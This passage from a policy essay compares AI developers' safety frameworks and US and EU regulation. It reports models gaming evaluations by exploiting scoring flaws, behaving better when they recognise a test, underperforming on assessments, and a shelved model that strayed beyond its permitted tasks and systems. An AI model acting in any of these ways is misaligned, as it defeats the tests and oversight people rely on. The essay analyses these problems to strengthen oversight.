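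xAI does not appear to have removed the limit to escape it, since Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 were both far below 50 per cent. But outsiders can no longer do what the LessWrong critic did. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company says that the model is below its framework's safety thresholds for knowledge that could help make biological or chemical weapons. The framework of June 2026 prints no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, three times the average expert's score, and a reader has no published figure to compare it with. If xAI ever wanted to present a dangerous result as acceptable, it could now conceal the gaming.

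### Anthropic: from tests to a staff survey

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved towards judgement for a different reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic tested for this with programming and research tasks that are much shorter than a researcher's job.

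A low score on such tests shows that a model cannot replace a researcher, because a researcher must at least be able to fix a small program. A high score proves much less, because a researcher also has to choose what to work on, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and carry a project through for months. Early models did badly enough for the tests to rule the ability out. Later models scored near the top of most of the tests, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next or showed how close any of them was to the threshold.

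Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey asking its own staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Staff are well placed to answer because they use the models every day and know what the job involves, much as the pollution officials in Gujarat knew things about local factories that their files did not contain. But Anthropic's staff have an interest in the answer, because crossing the threshold would oblige the company to adopt costly safeguards. The company also chooses whom to ask and how to word the question.

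The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the answers. Suppose that in a hypothetical survey, 3 of 20 employees say the model could already do the job. The model is well below the threshold if a majority must say so, but has crossed it if one credible report is enough. The three may have misunderstood the question, or they may work in the part of the company where the model is strongest. A manager who checks with them may be correcting an error or talking them out of an inconvenient answer, and the published total would look the same in both cases. Anthropic could reduce this problem by settling the question, the respondents and the rule before the model exists, and by letting an outside body collect the answers.

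Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Anthropic now relies on regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses how dangerous its models are and argues that its safeguards are enough, and on a public plan for improving those safeguards. It also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

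Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The first was that evaluations were not advanced enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rule that depended on a clear answer did not work. The second was that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Critics replied that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise as its models approached the thresholds. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed lines, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm.

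Anthropic's first reason is sound for the tests, because keeping a pass mark that every new model exceeds would have produced either a permanent alarm or a habit of ignoring it. The second reason, competition, does not make the judgement of danger more accurate. Under the new policy, a decision to pause depends partly on the size of Anthropic's lead, which the company estimates itself and which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. A Risk Report is close to a safety case that the company writes about its own model, so it needs critical readers, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

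### OpenAI: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI also defines its thresholds in words. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model at its "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a model at its "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model to be ready before release, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

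In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This wording reverses the burden of proof that staff at the American nuclear regulator applied to Davis-Besse. A developer that treats a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise will apply some unnecessary safeguards but miss fewer dangerous models.

A Critical classification does not by itself keep a model off the market. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, limiting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges both the classification and the safeguards. When a company readily concedes that a model may be dangerous, more therefore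 depends on its judgement of the safeguards.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the tasks and systems it had permission to use. The three categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. None of them directly covers a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's decision relied on judgement, and a company that only checked its thresholds could have released the model.

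This is one of the clearest examples of a company using judgement to identify a danger that its written thresholds left out, and OpenAI gave up a product launch as a result. But this is a single decision, which outsiders know about through a newspaper. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many models went on sale despite similar doubts.

### How to count cheating

Measurements of AI models also depend on decisions that the final figure doesn't show. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three came from the same attempts, but the model had cheated in some of them, and METR counted those in different ways.

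Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person about 30 hours. In 13 attempts it doesn't cheat, and it succeeds in 7 and fails in 6. In the other 7, it gets a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

| Treatment of the 7 cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 7 of 20, or 35% | under 30 hours |
| Leave out | 7 of 13, or 54% | over 30 hours |
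| Count as successes | 14 of 20, or 70% | well over 30 hours |

Each choice is defensible. An employer who wants to know how much useful work the model does should count cheating as failure. But this can understate the model's ability, because some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Someone worried about a model escaping its controls may see finding an unintended shortcut as an ability in itself.

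If a framework required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the threshold at 11.3 hours or over it at 71, depending on how cheating attempts are counted. A developer that picked its method after seeing the results could choose which side of the threshold the model fell on, much as banks with little capital chose convenient assumptions for their risk models. METR published all three figures and did not regard them as robust, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method. A framework with a numerical threshold would need to set the counting rule in advance, and testers would still have to judge which attempts were cheating.

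### When the model can tell that it is a test

In all the earlier cases, people did the gaming. A valve on an oil platform closes or sticks in the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so a test is good evidence of how it normally works unless the operator has prepared it for the visit. An AI model, however, may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. xAI warned in its December 2025 framework that a system may do this intentionally or unintentionally.

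A model can appear safer than it is without having a hidden plan. Developers reward models during training for behaving well, often in artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and xAI describes training Grok 4.20 partly in this way. A model may learn to be honest everywhere or only in such situations, and either way it would pass a test that resembles the training. Tests of dangerous abilities can also make a model look safer than it is, if it does worse than it could when the task looks like an assessment.

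Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 60 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4 per cent. If the next version behaves the same in real use but recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent. If more capable models are both more dangerous and better at recognising tests, the tests understate misbehaviour most in the most dangerous models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that under such conditions selecting for a better score can make the true result much worse.

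Testers can check a model's writing for signs that it recognises a test. In its audits of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model remarked on being tested in 9 per cent of cases, and added that this did not rule out unstated awareness. Discarding those cases may help very little. If the model in the example recognises 60 tests in 100 but mentions it in only 9, the testers keep 91 results, of which 51 are misleading. The measured rate rises from 4 per cent to about 4.4, although the true rate is 10.

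Replacing the score with judgement does not solve this problem, because an expert who reads the transcripts sees the same unusually good behaviour. Staff who work with a model every day may have better evidence because they mostly see ordinary use, which is an argument for Anthropic's survey. Developers can also make tests more realistic, which xAI says it is trying to do, or monitor models after release. Monitoring is an independent check, like the survey of English emergency patients, provided that developers define misbehaviour the same way in tests and in use. But monitoring misses behaviour that is too rare to observe, and developers need to know whether their tests are wrong before a catastrophe happens.

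## Regulating AI developers: what laws ask for and which designs the evidence supports

Lawmakers in Europe and in three American states now expect the largest AI developers to have a safety framework, but they let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. These figures set how bad an event must be for the law to cover it, but not how likely it is allowed to be. The working target for American reactors specifies both a type of accident and a frequency of 1 in 10,000 years. One AI developer could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a catastrophe and another 1 in a million, and both could comply if they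 followed their own published frameworks.

### What each law leaves to the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A developer that signs must define "measurable" tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. It must add a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

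The Code limits this freedom mainly by making the developer explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before release, the developer must send the Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. If a developer forecasts 2028 and gets there in 2026, the Office can measure the discrepancy, which makes this part of the judgement harder to game in secret.

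California and New York require less. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues note, but not for missing a minimum that applies to every company. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both models answer 1 in 10, only the first developer has clearly broken its framework. There is no evidence that xAI removed its pass marks in June 2026 for this reason, but a cautious lawyer could recommend the same change to any developer.

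Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, generally tracks California's and New York's laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish transparency reports and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor judges whether the company is in "substantial compliance", and the company then publishes a summary and a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

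The auditor still works from the developer's own framework. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, an auditor could have reported the breach of its limit on dishonesty, but under the June 2026 framework the auditor would have to decide whether the company's "overall judgment" was reasonable. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems. This may be as valuable as the audit, but only if managers act on the reports, unlike the officials who dismissed the early warnings about the Nimrod fleet.

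The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in late September 2026, has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (text in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company will have an outside auditor assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intended, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

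### Why estimates of AI risk are weak

A government could add the maximum probability that the standard lacks if developers could estimate probabilities well enough to be held to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* why developers cannot yet make such estimates. They drew on a workshop of 22 experts, and they favour quantitative methods themselves, so they have no motive to exaggerate the difficulties.

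Their most serious problem is that there are no outcomes to check an estimate against. A bank regulator can compare a value-at-risk model with 250 days of trading results. Reactor analysts have long records of pump and valve failures, even though meltdowns are rare. The catastrophes that AI laws address have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without such events, which the model is meant to help prevent.

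Experts also disagree about what the model should look like. Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.5 multiplied by itself five times). If an attacker who is skilled enough for one step is skilled enough for all of them, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. An analyst can therefore change the answer sixteenfold with an assumption that no reader would notice in the final figure. Adding the missing connections is difficult, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs and there is hardly any data on them.

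A model also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so Jackson and colleagues suspect that many estimates are lower bounds. Lower bounds are useful for deciding which danger to tackle first, but a regulator who wants to know that the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed the attack in none of its 15 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in 6 of 10. A yearly risk assessment based on the first result would have been wrong within five months.

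Where data are missing, analysts ask experts for their opinions. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers have begun using AI models to simulate expert judgements. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the same kind of system that poses the danger is used to estimate it.

Weak estimates can still help people choose between safeguards. Two risk models may produce very different estimates of the expected damage but still show the same safeguard reducing it most. Similarly, the teams that assessed the ammonia plant agreed better on the ranking of accidents than on their frequency. But the estimates cannot yet support a numerical threshold that developers must meet.

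### Thresholds that inform and thresholds that bind

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept this limitation and propose using the numbers indirectly. Somebody, ideally a regulator, would set a limit on risk. Analysts would then work out which abilities would push a model past that limit, and companies would make most of their decisions by testing for those abilities. The American reactor regulator similarly replaced a goal about deaths with a target for core damage.

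Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass poisoning. Analysts believe that 200 people a year try to cause one, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI. The limit allows the model to add 5 in 10 million to each person's chance, so it may make each attacker up to six times as likely to succeed. The capability threshold is the level of help that would have this effect. But nobody knows the number of attackers to within a factor of ten, and if 2,000 people try each year, the same limit allows the model to make each of them only one and a half times as likely to succeed.

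For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also expect a binding threshold to encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, as it did for banks with little capital. But they argue that setting a threshold in advance prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A fixed, binding threshold therefore stops a company from loosening the limit but gives it a reason to distort its risk estimate. If the threshold only informs the decision, the company has less reason to distort the estimate but more room to explain away a bad one, as JPMorgan's managers did when a model predicted a loss of $6.3 billion.

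Anterola and colleagues propose shared minimum thresholds that an outsider could check. Companies currently define their limits in incompatible ways. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, Google DeepMind's describes the harm it would add, and Anthropic's current policy has no threshold. Under the proposed minimum, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts that testers set in advance. The budget matters because models do better with more computing.

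This proposal is the easiest to check, but its statistical rule does not protect against chance in the way Anterola and colleagues describe. The rule applies only when the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the result) is above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, but with the interval they specify, a single success is always enough. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a range that starts at about 0.25 per cent. Any completion therefore triggers the rule, which is defensible as a precaution.

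The opposite error is more dangerous. A model that completes the attack in 5 per cent of attempts will fail every attempt in about 60 per cent of ten-attempt tests, and so appear to be below the floor. With 50 attempts, the chance of this error falls to about 8 per cent. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore prefer a short test, so somebody else should choose the number of attempts.

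Anterola and colleagues also calculate how much harm such a model could do, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public release would add about $67 billion. However, the $500 billion could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and by the same arithmetic the permitted access ranges from 7.5 per cent to 0.75 per cent. They call their inputs illustrative and do not base the floor on them, and they conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to set a floor. This restraint counts in the method's favour, because it shows where a number would be falsely precise.

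"From Principles to Rules", by Schuett and a different group of co-authors, recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad principles under close supervision, then write more specific rules as they learn what works. Rules written now might well preserve mistakes, as the old offshore regulations did. But the plan relies most on officials' judgement at the start, when they have the least experience. Northern Rock showed that broad principles achieve little without close supervision.

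### ALARP and safety cases for AI

Some legal scholars read the AI Act as a version of ALARP. They match the uses of AI that the Act bans, such as social scoring by governments, to the unacceptable band of risk in British regulation. They match "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to the tolerable band, and the many uses with no special duties to the broadly acceptable band. For high-risk systems, the Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

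Both schemes use bands, but they assign them differently. A British nuclear site moves between bands when its estimated risk changes, whereas an AI system's band depends mainly on its use, so its developer cannot reach a lower band by revising a probability. The developer can try to describe the use differently, but customers and competitors can see what the product does.

For the most advanced models, ALARP would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would help a regulator that knows less than the company. But British inspectors rely mainly on relevant good practice, and AI developers have had only a few years to establish any. The EU Code similarly calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which risk-modelling methods qualify.

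Without good practice to fall back on, the decision would depend on weighing risk against cost, which is where the estimates are weakest. Suppose a developer could repair a weak safeguard by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $2 billion in lost sales. The weakness might allow an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million a death, the loss would be $1 trillion. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, avoiding it is worth $1 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the developer must accept the delay. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it need spend only $300 million and may release the model at once. No available evidence could tell a regulator which probability is right. (All these figures are invented.)

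Safety cases have had more support from the companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have drafted templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), two safety researchers and a law scholar at the University of York, argue that this work uses the name without following the method. AI researchers mostly write the argument after they have trained the model, to justify releasing it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, they write, and not merely because it did not fail in testing.

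The Nimrod case supports this criticism, since its assessors also worked backwards from an existing aircraft that everyone assumed was safe. A developer that had to record its reasoning during training would find it harder to select only reassuring evidence at the end. But engineers understand how an engine's parts produce its behaviour much better than AI researchers understand how training produces a model's behaviour, so the safety argument will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished model than it does in aviation.

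Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because goal-setting regulation depends on flexibility. The North Sea inspections of 2004 to 2007 weaken this objection, because they found many performance standards too vague to test. A developer's overall argument can remain flexible while its supporting claims, such as how many attacks a filter stops, include figures that an outsider could check.

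### What AI regulators can do today

Judgement-based regulation worked best in the earlier cases where officials understood the business, could inspect it and halt its activities, had to give reasons that others could read, and had some evidence that the firm did not produce. No AI regulator meets all of these conditions yet.

| Regime | Power over the developer | What the public can see | Outside check |
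|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Commission can demand information and access to models, and order recalls | The AI Office treats developers' submissions as confidential | The AI Office, and evaluators whom the developer selects |
| California and New York | Penalties, but no approval before release | The developer's framework | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois | Penalties, but no approval before release | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | From 2028, an auditor whom the developer hires |
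| White House accord | None | No public report promised | An auditor whom the developer hires |

The European powers are the strongest, but they date only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so there is little record of how officials use them. An AI developer sends its report to the AI Office before release but does not have to wait for approval, whereas an offshore operator needs HSE to accept its safety case. If the Office found a problem after release, it would have to recall a model that customers were already using. That would probably be harder than closing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant a few weeks early, which American officials found difficult.

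Expertise and the power to enforce rules are also in different institutions. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They said the staff were excellent but so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment, because it had hired specialists from the leading companies, but that institute has no regulation to enforce.

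In the United States, officials may see models early without the public learning what they conclude. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The framework for these reviews is confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The government has good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret, but much less reason to hide the review criteria. Unless it publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies alike.

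Private auditors could make up for some of the missing capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor depends less on what the company says. The best current practice is at the first level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An auditor in Illinois in 2028 may therefore be unable to detect the kind of misleading presentation BAE Systems gave when it handed over the Nimrod's safety case. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their account of what auditors cannot do runs against that interest.

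Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as the auditor's skill. Illinois requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts, but the developer hires them, as factories in Gujarat once did. Random assignment, central payment and rechecks made auditors there report far more honestly, and Jackson and colleagues suggest random assignment for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping for a lenient auditor and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, so random assignment would have few to draw from at first, but central payment could start immediately.

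### Combining limits with judgement

Most of the earlier regimes combined a number with judgement, and AI regulators could do the same. One model is British radiation law, which sets a dose limit and requires exposures below it to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A comparable rule for AI might ban the public release of any model whose safeguards stop fewer than, say, 99 per cent of a standard set of attacks, and require the developer to justify any remaining risk. The limit should apply to something a tester can count, because if it applied to estimated catastrophes, developers and regulators would just argue about the estimate instead.

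This design has two weaknesses. Developers can train their safeguards on the standard attacks, which makes the score a poor measure of protection against new ones. Regulators may also come to use less judgement below the limit, because an official with little time will be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety. If the regulator cannot challenge the developer's justification, the hybrid becomes only a numerical limit.

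A regulator can instead use a number to trigger scrutiny but never to grant approval. The AI Act already does this by presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues regard computing power as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure early on and so suitable as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed the threshold take on extra duties, but a model below it has not been shown to be safe. Developers gain less by gaming such a threshold than by gaming a pass mark, because at most they avoid scrutiny for a while.

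But a trigger can go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. A staff of 100 could assign ten officials to each of 10 companies, but only one official to every two models if it had to cover 200. Raising the threshold would restore the balance but exempt some capable models. The network attack test would have a similar problem, because once every new model crosses its floor, officials can no longer use it to decide where to look first. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a series of increasingly hard tests above that floor.

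Developers also benefit from escaping regulators' attention. American inspectors looked less closely at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant because they considered its owner a good performer, and this kind of reduced scrutiny lets a false negative grow into an accident. A regulator can limit the damage by examining a few randomly chosen models below the trigger every year. Random inspections in Gujarat were a poor way to find the worst polluters, but for AI they would be used to measure how often the trigger misses models it should catch.

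A third arrangement, similar to the output floor for banks, could let an AI developer's own assessment add safeguards to a shared minimum but never remove any. Once its required safeguards were down to that minimum, the developer would gain nothing from a more optimistic estimate. However, a company whose model is less dangerous than the test suggests would still have to meet the full minimum.

Some measures would strengthen any of these designs. Having a public institute test released products without notice would expose gaps between a developer's framework and its model's behaviour. Rotating the indicators would make it harder to train for the test, but would also make results harder to compare over time. Liability would make developers pay for harm that every test had missed, although no company could pay for the worst catastrophes.

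The evidence supports starting with the rules that require the least of regulators. A trigger with a published test and an outside tester requires a few specialists and the power to demand access, whereas ALARP or a licensing system built on safety cases requires a staff that can challenge the developer's best engineers. That is a reason to build up such a staff, and Britain's institute shows that governments can hire one. Until regulators have one, though, a duty that depends on their judgement would in practice leave the decision with the company. California, New York and Illinois could improve their laws without new inspectors by requiring frameworks to state in advance a measurable level at which each safeguard applies, as the EU Code does. A developer could still choose an easy level, but readers would see it, and removing it would break the law.
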